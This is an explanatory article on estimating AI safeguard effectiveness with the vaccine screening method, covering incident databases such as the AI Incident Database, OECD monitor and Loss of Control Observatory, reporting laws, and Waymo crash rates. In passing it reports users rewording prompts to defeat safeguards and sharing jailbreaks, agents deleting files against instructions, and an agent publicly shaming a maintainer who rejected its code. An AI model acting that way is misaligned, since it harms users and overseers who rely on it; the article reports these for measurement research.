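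The confounding seen in Israel can also bias the formula's estimate. Torvaldsen and McIntyre (2002), in *Observational methods in epidemiologic assessment of vaccine effectiveness*, repeat Farrington's example of two groups of equal size. In one, coverage is 90% and 50 of the 100 cases are vaccinated. In the other, coverage is 50% and 1 of the 10 cases is vaccinated. The formula estimates effectiveness at 89% in each group, but at only 63% when the groups are combined, with 70% coverage and 51 of 110 cases vaccinated. Something similar could happen if companies put their strictest filters on medical chatbots because medical questions are risky. Those filters would look worse than they are unless the analyst separated medical sessions from the rest, which would require a coverage figure for each kind of session.

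### When coverage is uncertain

The example assumed that somebody knew the coverage exactly. If the analyst has to guess what share of sessions used safety-trained models, the same 190 and 50 incidents can make the training look excellent or almost worthless. A guess of 97% gives an effectiveness of 88%, a guess of 90% gives 58%, and a guess of 80% gives 5%.

The estimate is this sensitive because it depends on the small group of sessions without the safeguard. Lowering coverage from 95% to 90% hardly changes the number of safeguarded sessions, but it doubles the number of unsafeguarded ones from 5 million to 10 million. The 50 harms in that group then give a rate of 5 per million instead of 10. To put E between 70% and 85%, the analyst would have to know that coverage was between about 93% and 96%. Chen and Orenstein warn that the method is most prone to error when coverage is very high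 or very low. Torvaldsen and McIntyre warn that overestimating coverage inflates the effectiveness estimate, most noticeably when coverage is above 80%.

The quick test is less sensitive to errors in the coverage estimate. In this example, the safeguard helps as long as coverage is above 79% and the two groups of sessions are otherwise similar, so an analyst who is sure only that coverage is at least 90% can still conclude that the safeguard probably helps. Someone who argues that safety training fails because 79% of incidents involve safety-trained models may therefore be citing evidence that it works.

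Uncertain coverage can even reverse the result, as it did in England in 2021. Official figures showed 1,116 COVID-19 cases per 100,000 fully vaccinated people in their forties and 880 per 100,000 unvaccinated people. The Guardian's *Take care with claims about unvaccinated case rates* explains that officials took the population from a register based on family doctors' records, which listed 8.1 million people of that age. The Office for National Statistics' census-based estimate was 7.1 million. Names on the register with no real person behind them were counted as unvaccinated, which lowered that group's case rate. The public health agency, UKHSA (2021), acknowledged that with so many people vaccinated, even a small number of extra names had this effect.

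Unvaccinated people had a lower case rate than vaccinated people in every adult age band except the youngest when the rates were calculated using the register's population. They had a higher rate in every band below 80 when the census-based population was used instead, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Communicating data is more than just presenting the numbers*. The census-based estimates were also flawed, so the true rates remained uncertain. In *Ed Humpherson to Dr Jenny Harries COVID 19 vaccine surveillance statistics*, the head of the regulator, Humpherson (2021), told the agency that its choice of register had led to "large systematic biases" in the rates for unvaccinated people.

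Mistakes in sorting the incidents also matter. Chen and Orenstein describe a 1988 measles outbreak in Burundi in which the estimate of the vaccine's effectiveness rose with every correction. It was 51% when investigators counted all children without a vaccination card as unvaccinated, and 59% when they left those children out. It rose to 67% when they counted only illnesses with the typical symptoms of measles, and to 73% when they also left out the youngest babies. Similarly, an AI system may have had a filter even if the incident report doesn't mention one. And an analyst who wants to know whether a filter prevents encouragement of self-harm should leave out complaints about copyright, which the filter was never meant to prevent.

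The derivation also assumed that harms are equally likely to come to light with and without the safeguard. If they aren't, the formula measures the safeguard's effect on reporting as well as its effect on harm. The error can go in either direction:

- In Germany, most compulsory testing ended in the summer of 2022, but vaccinated people went on testing themselves more than unvaccinated people did. The estimated effectiveness against symptomatic illness fell sharply, as Perumal, Schönfeld and Wichmann (2024), in *Application of the screening method for estimating COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness*, report, and Germany's public health institute stopped publishing that estimate.
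- In a British outbreak of whooping cough in 1987, doctors had notified the authorities of only 31 of 90 probable cases, apparently because they were slower to suspect the disease in vaccinated children. Torvaldsen and McIntyre give the vaccine's effectiveness as 88% based on the notified cases and 75% once the other probable cases were included.

### When nearly every system has the safeguard

Nearly all commercial chatbots are safety-trained, so the true coverage of safety training could be 99% or more. At that level, the method has very few other models to compare them with. If 237 of 240 incidents involve safety-trained models, the estimated effectiveness is 20% at 99% coverage, 60% at 99.5%, and 84% at 99.8%. A single incident also makes a large difference. At 99.5% coverage, the estimate falls from 60% to 40% if only two incidents, rather than three, involve models without safety training.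 With four, it rises to 70%.

The few sessions without safety training are also a poor comparison group. They would include sessions with raw models that nobody has trained to refuse anything, and with copies whose safety training a user has deliberately removed. People who go to that trouble probably want different things from people who ask a commercial chatbot for a recipe.

At 100% coverage, as in Devlin's thought experiment, there is no unprotected group to compare with, and the formula divides by zero. A leaflet from North Dakota Health and Human Services illustrates this with a hockey team. In the first season, 2 of the 10 players with helmets injure their heads, as do 6 of the 10 without. Helmets therefore prevent two thirds of head injuries. In the second season, all 20 players wear helmets, and 4 injure their heads. Injuries among helmeted players have doubled, and their share of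 the total has risen from 25% to 100%, but the team has half as many injuries. Someone who saw only the second season could not tell whether helmets helped. The first season provides a comparison, as long as the players with and without helmets were equally rough.

Even at full coverage, researchers can compare different versions or strengths of a safeguard. Morris found that Israelis over 60 with a booster died of COVID-19 at about a fifth of the rate of those with only the original doses, a comparison that required no unvaccinated people. Flannery and colleagues describe how British researchers used the screening method to assess two schedules for a vaccine against Hib, a bacterium that can cause meningitis. Three doses in infancy were more than 60% effective, but protection waned after two years. A single dose after the first birthday was 97% effective for the first two years and still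 gave protection later. These findings helped persuade the authorities to add a booster to the infant schedule.

The same calculation works for two versions of a chatbot in use at the same time. Coverage becomes the share of sessions on the newer version, the incident share becomes the share of incidents on it, and E measures how much safer it is than the older one. Mengesha and colleagues reported that bad responses about self-harm fell from 20% to 8% with the October update to GPT-5, which gives an E of 60%. That figure doesn't measure the effect of safety training as a whole, because the older version had already been through a great deal of it.

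### How far the comparison with vaccines goes

The formula applies to AI as well as to vaccines because it needs only a share of incidents and a share of use. But epidemiologists can usually rely on conditions that are much less common with AI.

A chatbot may have to deal with people who are trying to defeat its safeguards. Someone who wants it to explain how to make a weapon can reword the request in a minute or try a different chatbot. Germs also get around vaccines, but they evolve by chance, over months or years. After the United States introduced a vaccine against seven strains of pneumococcus, infections with other strains increased, and Cohen, Taylor and colleagues (2012) warn in *An Assessment of the Screening Method to Evaluate Vaccine Effectiveness* that this could distort estimates from the screening method.

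That person can also post the successful wording online, where thousands of others can find it and use it on the same model. Vaccine failures don't spread like this, because one vaccinated person's infection doesn't disable the vaccine in everybody else. So if 240 incidents come from five such tricks, they are much weaker evidence about a safeguard than 240 separate failures would be. The comparison with vaccines works better for accidental harm, such as a wrong answer about a medicine's dose, where nobody is attacking the safeguard.

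AI safeguards also change faster than vaccines do. Cohen and colleagues explain that the screening method assumes fairly stable coverage and an unvaccinated group large enough for the disease to keep circulating. Health agencies can partly get around this by making estimates for short periods. Germany made a new one for every four weeks, and it had 1.6 million symptomatic cases to work with in the first six months. A company might change its model or filters every month, so an estimate for a whole year would average over several different safeguards. But the AI Incident Database recorded only 362 incidents in 2025, across every kind of system and harm. If an analyst divided them by month, product and type of harm, most groups would contain one incident or none. Perumal and colleagues found that estimates from groups that small "fluctuated wildly".

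The largest difference from vaccination data may be that nobody keeps a register of which AI sessions had safeguards. German doctors and vaccination centers had to report every COVID-19 vaccination daily. An AI equivalent would record the model version and active filters for each session. Companies presumably have much of this information about their own services, but there seems to be no combined record, and developers may have no record of sessions on models that people download and run at home.

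Even a full register would leave some sessions hard to classify. The screening method counts everyone as either vaccinated or unvaccinated, so epidemiologists leave out people who have had only some of their doses. A chatbot might have safety training but no output filter, or a filter that the business using it has loosened. An analyst would have to choose one safeguard to study and find its coverage. Perumal and colleagues had a national vaccination database and well over a million cases, and they still advised using their results "as rough guidance only". An estimate of an AI safeguard's effectiveness should get less weight than theirs if it relies on a guess about coverage.

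## What do AI incident databases and reporting laws record?

To use the screening method on an AI safeguard, an analyst needs a list of incidents that shows what share happened with the safeguard in place. Epidemiologists can often get such a list from doctors and laboratories with a legal duty to report cases. Most lists of AI incidents start from what journalists chose to report.

### How an event becomes an entry

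Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps between a harm and a database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognize that an AI system was involved, and make a record that survives. The record then has to reach a person who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. The reporting probability, q, is the chance that a harm passes all six steps. If half the harms that reached each step passed it, fewer than 2% of all harms would enter the database. If journalists then took more interest, and three quarters passed the fourth step instead of half, the count would rise by 50% with no change in the number of harms.

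Incident databases record some harms far more readily than others. If an American chatbot gives a shocking answer that goes viral and the company issues a statement, the incident will almost certainly become an entry. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalizes people from certain postcodes. Nobody affected can afford to sue, no reporter hears of it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

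The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, mostly news articles but also legal filings, academic papers and social media posts. By spring 2026, 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. Most of them apparently send in whatever they come across, though some also run keyword searches. The count could therefore rise or fall with the effort of a few busy contributors. Human editors decide whether each submission describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. McGregor (2026), who heads the nonprofit behind the database, describes its first 6,173 reports as "6,173 debates" in a set of slides titled *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*. The database held 1,460 incidents that spring. By late September, the newest entry on its front page was number 1,697, although entry numbers are only a rough guide to the total.

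The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* relies on software instead of editors. Language models label clusters of articles from a news-tracking platform as incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) or neither. In spring 2026 the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, together about ten times as many entries as the AI Incident Database. By mid-September, its front page listed a total of about 17,600.

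Many of those entries have little to do with whether a safeguard worked. The hazards logged over a few days that September include a Chinese minister's warning about espionage, a UN official's call for regulation, and a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive that AI agents might be able to take over the internet within a year. The incidents include a battle in which a Ukrainian naval drone destroyed a Russian one, where the AI presumably did what its operators wanted. The OECD also notes that incidents have been getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Measuring incidents as a share of AI news corrects for the press's growing interest in AI, but not for the growing use of AI.

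Another archive, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), also indexes public reports and covers controversies as well as harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* drew on all three archives for its 1,331 incidents involving children. The OECD monitor supplied 1,143 of them, AIAAIC 141 and the AI Incident Database 47. Although the researchers applied the same criteria to every archive and removed duplicates, they took 24 times as many cases from the OECD monitor as from the AI Incident Database. Part of that gap may depend on which archive they credited when several held the same event. Even so, a reader would get a very different impression from each archive of how often AI harms children.

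The MIT tracker uses language models to classify the reports in the AI Incident Database along five sets of categories, and adds no incidents of its own (*AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, 2026). The sorting is useful because a total can hide opposite trends. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, used the tracker to show that reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, while reports of malicious AI use had grown eightfold since 2022. But the tracker can't confirm the database's totals, because the database, the tracker and Stanford's annual survey all rely on the same collection of news stories.

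### Posts on X instead of news stories

An AI agent that ignores an instruction and deletes some files rarely makes the news, but its user may well complain online. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, collects such complaints. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes how the project works. It looks for "scheming", defined as the covert pursuit of goals that the system's developers or users don't share, and for lesser behavior that resembles scheming or might lead to it.

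Researchers searched X for posts that mentioned AI alongside a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and that included either an image or a link to a shared chat. They collected 3,391,950 posts from between October 12, 2025 and March 12, 2026. A cheap language model filtered out about 95% of these, leaving 183,420. A stronger model then scored each remaining post out of 9 for how convincingly it showed scheming or similar behavior. Of these, 895 scored 5 or more, and merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents. In the highest-scoring incident, an AI agent submitted code to a widely used software project, and when the volunteer in charge rejected it, the agent published a blog post shaming him.

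| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | Loss of Control Observatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts from | Articles and documents that people submit | Clusters of news articles | Posts on X with an image or a shared chat |
| Who sorts | Human editors | Language models | Language models, with some human review |
| What counts | Alleged harm or near harm involving AI | Harm, or plausible future harm | Evidence of scheming or related behavior |
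| Merging | Editors attach each report to an incident | Software groups articles over four days | Software groups similar posts, and people check viral cases |
| Size | 1,460 incidents (spring 2026) | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (spring 2026) | 698 incidents (October 2025 to March 2026) |

Monthly incidents rose by a factor of 4.9, from 65 at the start of the period to 319 at the end. Because people might simply have been posting more, Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared this rise with that of posts that passed the first filter, which rose by a factor of 1.7, and of negative posts about AI in general, which rose by a factor of 1.3. These comparisons are a partial check on q, because all three numbers should have risen by similar factors if people had only become keener to complain about AI.

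The comparisons don't correct for exposure, because they measure how much people talk about AI, not how much they use it. If people gave five times as many tasks to AI agents in March as in October, incidents could have risen fivefold with no change in the harm rate. The count also depends heavily on the researchers' cutoff, since 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5, the lowest qualifying score. In a test of only 52 posts, the stronger model's scores matched those of human experts about as well as the experts' scores matched each other.

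In August 2026, the Observatory released new figures, which news outlets reported under headlines such as The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). A Chinese report, IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), gives the numbers as 306 cases in July and 158 in June. The increase is so large because June's count was unusually low. The earlier paper had counted 319 incidents in the 32 days to March 12, or about 10 a day, and July's rate was about the same. IT之家 puts the total for 2026 so far at 1,664, an average of over 200 a month. On these figures, cases rose steeply over the winter, dropped by June and returned in July to roughly their March level.

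InternetUA's Ukrainian report *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026) says the Observatory described the latest two months as the highest on record. That is hard to reconcile with the figure of 319 for March unless the Observatory has changed its method. InternetUA also relays a caution, seldom included in headlines, that the spread of AI tools and people's willingness to post about problems both affect the figures.

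### What counts as one incident

The editors of an incident database have to decide what counts as one incident, and their decision can greatly change the count. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process or when the harm ended. Editors could record the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for each family.

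Popular chatbots make the choice harder, because the same fault can recur in thousands of conversations. The database's editors call such repeats "variants" of a known incident. They also index harms to society as a whole, which may have no identifiable individual victim. Booth cites an estimate that xAI's chatbot Grok was at one point producing 6,700 sexualized images an hour, a rate of about 160,000 a day. A database could reasonably treat them as one incident, in which case a new filter that blocked nine tenths of the images would not change the number of entries.

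Conversely, one event can become several entries. The OECD monitor groups articles over a rolling four-day window, but stories about a death may appear for months, when it happens, when the family sues and when the case settles. The software may treat each wave of coverage as a new event. It can also split a single wave into separate entries. For September 12, 2026, the monitor lists one hazard in which AI executives call for slower development and another in which two of the same executives agree to slow down.

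Both problems affected Mengesha and colleagues' search for chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm. Two composite entries in the AI Incident Database accounted for nearly all of the estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harms for 2025. Neither entry describes an event that happened to a particular person. One covers OpenAI's statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other covers an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm.

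A search of the OECD monitor found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, an almost tenfold rise. Removing duplicates and composite stories left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. Dividing the original 77 by even a perfect measure of chatbot use would therefore have produced a meaningless rate.

The OECD's monitor also logged the news about the Observatory's July figures as one composite entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). More than 300 incidents in the Observatory's collection therefore count as a single incident in the OECD's.

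### Late entries and news about news

Some incidents are added to databases years after they happen. In September 2026, the newest entries on the front page of the AI Incident Database included the October 2022 arrest of a Kansas police lieutenant for tracking his wife with a license-plate reader, and an October 2024 knife attack on three children in Zurich. The Zurich entry relies on an article about the indictment, which revealed that the attacker had used ChatGPT in his planning. Someone following the news closely in 2024 might have had no reason to call the attack an AI incident.

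Delays also vary by subject. Abraham and colleagues put the average at 170 days for incidents involving driverless cars. For deepfakes (fake images, video or audio made with AI), the median since 2021 was one day. A count of recent incidents will therefore include nearly all the deepfakes the database will ever list but miss some of the driverless car incidents, which makes deepfakes look like a larger share of incidents than they are.

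The count for a given year also keeps growing after the year ends, so analysts need to know whether a total is based on the date of the incident or the date of the entry. Editors added 148 entries between May and July 2026, according to a roundup by the AI Incident Database (2026), but the dates listed beside them are those of the incidents. The 148 is therefore the number of entries added in those months, not the number of AI incidents that occurred in them.

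Because the database is a respected source, its publications can become news. In early 2026, it published a blog post stating that "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". Four days later, The Guardian ran an article headlined "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". Abraham and colleagues, who include the head of the nonprofit behind the database, recount this episode self-critically. They see it as a sign of how much the public wants such judgments and how careful the people making them need to be.

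The blog post drew on an archive made mostly of news stories, and a newspaper then presented the post to readers as research. Its claim may well be true. Daniel Atherton, who wrote the post and edits the database, was more cautious when he told Booth that the rise in recorded incidents partly reflects greater media scrutiny of AI, and that journalists cover only some of the incidents that happen.

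### Checking the news against compulsory reports

California's rules for driverless cars provide a rare chance to test a news-based record against a compulsory one. Abraham and colleagues found a correlation of 0.12 between the two monthly series, which was only part of their test. They say the series overlap for 85 months. The dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74 months, but their percentages fit 85, so the dates are probably wrong.

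In those months, the AI Incident Database recorded at most four incidents involving driverless cars in any month, and none in 46 of the months. The state recorded as many as 22 collisions in a month. A correlation of 0.123 means a straight-line relation with one series accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Shifting the news-based series by two months, to allow for slow coverage, raised the correlation to 0.199. That was the best result for any shift of up to six months in either direction, and it was not statistically significant.

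Abraham and colleagues then tried a less demanding comparison. They had defined six phases for a type of harm, modeled on the phases of an epidemic, which run from no recorded cases through rapid expansion to rare and under control. They used the same rules to assign every month in each series to a phase. The two series agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced agreement in 9.7%. A statistic called Cohen's kappa expresses how far agreement exceeds chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

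κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

So the news-based record was almost useless for working out which phase the collisions were in. A method for detecting sudden changes found five in the state's data and three in the news-based data, but only two matched. The news-based data missed the shifts in the state's collisions in April 2020, December 2021 and August 2023. Abraham and colleagues think the pandemic and the suspension of the driverless taxi company Cruise probably explain some of these shifts.

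The test may be slightly unfair to the database. It put all 46 months without a news-based incident in the phase for no recorded cases, but never put the state's data in that phase, so the two series could have agreed in at most 46% of months. With so few incidents, even a fair random sample of the state's collisions would have followed the full count only loosely. The database also seems to include some incidents from outside California and some involving Teslas under a driver's supervision, which the state's program wouldn't cover. But these are all good reasons not to use the database's monthly counts as a measure of risk.

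The last part of the test accounted for exposure, using the annual mileage that companies must report to the state. Because the count was flat and the rate per mile fell, Abraham and colleagues conclude that growing deployment explains the incidents, rather than growing risk.

That is a plausible reading, but the evidence for it is weak. The p-value for the fall in the rate was 0.274. If the true rate had not been changing at all, chance would produce a trend at least that steep about 27% of the time. The incidents in the numerator also seem to be the news-based ones, so a press that was losing interest in minor crashes could have produced the same decline. (Crash rates based on compulsory reports are better evidence about driverless cars.)

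Abraham and colleagues learned more from reading the database's entries than from counting them by month. From the entries alone, they identified Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival in California by June 2022, and the October 2023 incident that led Cruise to withdraw. They report that two of these events coincide with important shifts in the collision data. Their existing knowledge of the industry's history must have helped.

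### Estimating what the databases miss

Few kinds of AI harm have a compulsory record to check against. A method called capture–recapture can sometimes estimate the number of missing incidents from two incomplete lists. Ecologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then checking what share of a later catch is marked.

Suppose one database lists 60 incidents of some kind and another lists 50, and 30 incidents appear in both. The first database caught 30 of the second one's 50 incidents, or 60%. If it catches 60% of all incidents, and it has 60, then there must be 100 altogether. In general,

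estimated total = (number in list 1 × number in list 2) / number in both

which here is 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. The two databases contain 80 different incidents between them, so about 20 are in neither.

The calculation assumes that being on one list makes an incident no more likely to be on the other. This isn't true of two databases that both depend on the news. Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor draw on largely overlapping sources and record the same kinds of harm.

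If 200 incidents occurred but only 100 made the news, the two databases might record 60 and 50 of those 100, with 30 in both. The formula would still give 100, which is the number that made the news but half the number that occurred. A reader could not detect the error from the two lists, because the other 100 incidents appear in neither.

Poor matching has the opposite effect. If an analyst failed to recognize 10 of the 30 shared incidents, perhaps because the databases gave them different titles and dates, the estimate would rise from 100 to 150. Duplicates would also raise it if the analyst counted them as separate incidents that appear in only one database.

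The self-harm search shows how little the method could do with current data. For 2025, Mengesha and colleagues were left with six individual cases in the AI Incident Database and three in the OECD monitor. They don't say how many cases appeared in both. If all three of the monitor's cases were also among the six, the formula would give a total of six, and the AI Incident Database would appear to have missed none. If only one was, the total would be 18. Either total would cover only the kind of case that newspapers report.

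A better pairing would combine a news-based list with one that finds incidents another way, such as the Observatory's posts from X. Shaffer Shane and colleagues report finding too few of the incidents they look for in conventional databases, so the overlap would probably be small and the estimate unstable. With lists of 60 and 50 incidents, an overlap of two gives a total of 1,500, and an overlap of one gives 3,000. Even a stable estimate would give only the number of incidents, and an analyst would still need exposure to calculate a rate.

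### What the law requires

Companies know which model and filters were running during their own incidents, but journalists don't. News-based databases often lack even the company's name. Booth reports that the AI developer is unknown in more than a third of the incidents recorded since 2023. When a scam circulates on Facebook, news stories name Facebook's owner, Meta, but seldom the tool used to make the scam. When the developer is unknown, database users can't tell whether the AI was safeguarded. Compulsory reporting by developers could fill these gaps, but current laws cover few incidents and require little of the information needed for an estimate.

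The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Under Article 73, companies that provide or use AI systems in areas the law considers high-risk must report serious incidents to national authorities. Under Article 55, developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones, must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Businesses that only use such a model don't have this duty. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the reports go to different parts of the EU system, that nobody has to combine or publish them, and that the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms most people would call serious.

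Neither article requires companies to report how much the system was used, so a regulator could not calculate a harm rate from the reports alone. The code of practice that accompanies the rules for general-purpose models is more useful on safeguards, because companies that sign it agree to analyze the cause of each serious incident, including any safeguard that failed or was bypassed. Those analyses would give a regulator some idea of the incident share but not of coverage, and they would leave out every occasion when the safeguard worked.

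Article 72 deals with monitoring instead of single events. It requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyze data on how the systems perform in use, and the code of practice has a similar measure for general-purpose models. A company could use this monitoring to calculate a harm rate by dividing harms by use. But neither text sets out a method of analysis, as Mengesha and colleagues note, so a company could probably comply without calculating one.

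The American state laws are narrower. California's SB 53 and, from 2027, New York's RAISE Act apply to a handful of developers of the most advanced models. They cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. Bad advice from a chatbot to thousands of people in distress would probably not qualify. Reports under both laws include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and a short description in plain language. A company could mention the amount of use or the safeguards in its description, but neither law has a field for them. Neither law requires individual reports to be made public.

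Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required or even encouraged AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026. That month, NIST, the US federal standards agency, held a workshop on managing AI incidents. McGregor spoke there and listed common data fields, incident management standards and shared terminology among the work still to do.

Such high thresholds also limit what can be learned from the reports. A law that produces five reports a year may help a regulator respond to those five emergencies, which is presumably what legislators intended. But five reports are too few to show whether a filter reduced harm by a third, because a drop from five to three could easily be chance. Frequent, less serious incidents are much more useful for measuring such a change, and these laws exclude them.

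California's older rules for driverless cars require more than any of these laws, because companies must report their mileage as well as their collisions. Abraham and colleagues could calculate a rate only because they had the mileage. A similar rule for chatbots might require developers to report how many sessions they ran each month on each model version and set of filters, and to name the version and filters in every incident report. An analyst could then work out both coverage and the incident share.

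## What should incidents be divided by?

Driverless cars are the AI systems whose harm rate is easiest to calculate, because a car can crash on any mile it drives and the company running it knows how many miles it drives. Santoro considers them the one area of AI where the missing denominator is largely not a problem. But the crash count also has to match the denominator, and three researchers had to read hundreds of crash reports to get a matching count for a study published in July 2026.

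### Crashes per million miles

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared human drivers with the driverless taxis of Waymo, the largest American operator, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The study was for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by car insurers. The crash data, from July 2021 to the end of 2024, came from reports that companies must send to the federal road safety agency, NHTSA. No federal rule makes companies report mileage, but Waymo publishes its own. Its rival Cruise released too little data for anyone to calculate a crash rate.

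The researchers started with 1,692 records and merged duplicates, leaving 977 incidents. They dropped about a quarter of these because the car was not on a public road, the automation was off, or they did not count the event as a crash, such as a parking gate coming down on the car. Dropping two more that had no usable description left 736.

Companies had to report any contact, whereas ordinary drivers often don't report a scraped bumper. The researchers therefore read the narrative of each of the 736 incidents and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed the cases where this didn't happen. They answered "yes" for 80 incidents and "maybe" for 79, and counted both groups, which together made up 22% of the total.

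Of those 159 crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with nobody at the wheel. These cars had driven 49.96 million miles, so the rate was

64 / 49.96 = 1.28 crashes per million miles

Human drivers in the same urban areas had about 900,000 police-reported crash involvements over 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Allowing for chance, the true reduction was probably between 60% and 75%.

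The 736 incidents include 372 with Waymo's driverless cars. Dividing all 372 by the mileage gives 7.4 per million miles, which is 83% higher than the human rate, but reading the narratives reversed that result. The calculation compares all Waymo incidents, however minor, with only the human crashes that were reported to police. An analyst could instead try to add the unreported human crashes. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the unreported share at around half, which would raise the human rate to about 8 per million miles. That is slightly above Waymo's rate, even though Waymo's includes bumps that few people would mention to anyone.

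The researchers' judgments were subjective, but they would have to be badly wrong to overturn the finding. If the researchers had counted only the 25 Waymo crashes they felt sure about, the rate would have been 0.5 per million, or 88% lower than for people. Waymo would have needed 203 reportable crashes to match the human rate, which means the researchers would have had to dismiss 139 of them by mistake.

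Their own check on these judgments is less reassuring than they suggest. The company reports noted police involvement in 68% of the crashes they had marked "yes", 42% of the "maybes" and 16% of the rest. Teoh and colleagues concluded that their count was, if anything, too high, because many of the crashes they included had no sign of police. But 16% of the 577 crashes they rejected is 92, more than the roughly 71 they included without any sign of police, which suggests the count was too low. As with the Blue cabs, the smaller percentage gives the larger number because it applies to a much larger group. If the same percentages applied to Waymo's driverless cars, police would have been involved in about 83 of their crashes, and the rate would be 1.7 per million, still 59% below the human rate. Police may also take more interest in a crash when one of the cars has no driver.

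The size of the advantage also depends on which crashes go into the numerator. Waymo's rate was 81% lower for crashes that injured someone. For serious crashes, Waymo's own figure is 95% lower, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). Part of the difference in injuries arises because nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed.

### Which miles?

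Axios's *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) calls the study some of the strongest evidence yet that driverless cars can be safer than human drivers, but notes that the advantage varied by city.

| | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference, all crashes | Difference, injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% | −81% |
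| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% | −76% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% | −77% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% | none at Waymo |

(Rates are crashes per million miles.)

The Austin result rests on two crashes. With one fewer, Waymo would have been 48% safer there instead of 3% more dangerous.

Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that Waymo's smaller advantage in San Francisco may reflect inconsistencies in what people report to the police. The injury figures support this. Human drivers around San Francisco had almost the same rate of injury crashes as those in Phoenix, 1.27 per million miles against 1.33, but only about half as many police-reported crashes overall. Most likely, far fewer minor crashes are recorded in San Francisco, which makes human drivers there look safer than they are.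 Arizona's lower reporting threshold, $300 of damage against California's $1,000, can explain only part of this, because Los Angeles has the same threshold as San Francisco. When only injury crashes are counted, Waymo's advantage is nearly the same in both places, though the estimates are based on seven crashes in Phoenix and five in San Francisco.

The overall figure of 68% could also have been misleading, because Waymo and human drivers split their miles differently among cities. Phoenix accounted for 56% of Waymo's miles but 43% of the human miles, while Los Angeles accounted for 10% of Waymo's and 41% of the human miles. This is the same problem as the differing ages of vaccinated and unvaccinated Israelis. If Waymo's cars had crashed at the human rate in each city, they would have had about 192 crashes. They had 64, which is 67% fewer, so the mix of cities hardly affected the result.

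The mix of roads can matter much more. Suppose people crash once per million miles on freeways and four times per million on city streets. Drivers who do three quarters of their miles on freeways will have 1.75 crashes per million overall, and equally good drivers who do a quarter of their miles there will have 3.25. A robotaxi that drives only on city streets and crashes twice per million miles would look worse than the first group and better than the second, although it crashes half as often as either group does on city streets.

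Teoh and colleagues removed freeway crashes and mileage from the human data. This addresses a caution in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) that Waymo's cars did not use highways, where crashes are typically rarer. Including them would probably have lowered the human crash rate and made Waymo look worse. Waymo's cars have since begun to use freeways, so the company's overall crash rate could fall in later years without any improvement in its driving.

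The crashes also differ in where they happened. Nearly half of Waymo's were on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. The human figures for San Francisco include Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo's cars mostly stayed in the city. Nobody publishes mileage by speed limit or neighborhood, so it is unclear whether Waymo drove on easier or harder streets.

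In the dark, Waymo had 41% of its crashes and human drivers had 27% of theirs. TechSpot also finds this unexpected, because some of the cars' sensors don't depend on daylight. This is base-rate neglect, since the share of crashes in the dark depends on the share of driving in the dark, and taxis may well do more of their driving at night. Per million miles driven, day and night combined, Waymo had 0.5 crashes in the dark and human drivers had 1.1. Waymo's cars could be as dangerous as human drivers at night only if the share of their driving done at night was less than half the share for human drivers.

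Someone with a different question may need a different unit. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that NAMIC, a trade association of insurers, wants credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of crashes before insurers price automated miles differently from human ones. Insurers' losses are in dollars, so if a car full of sensors crashes a third as often but costs three times as much to repair, the insurer pays the same per mile.

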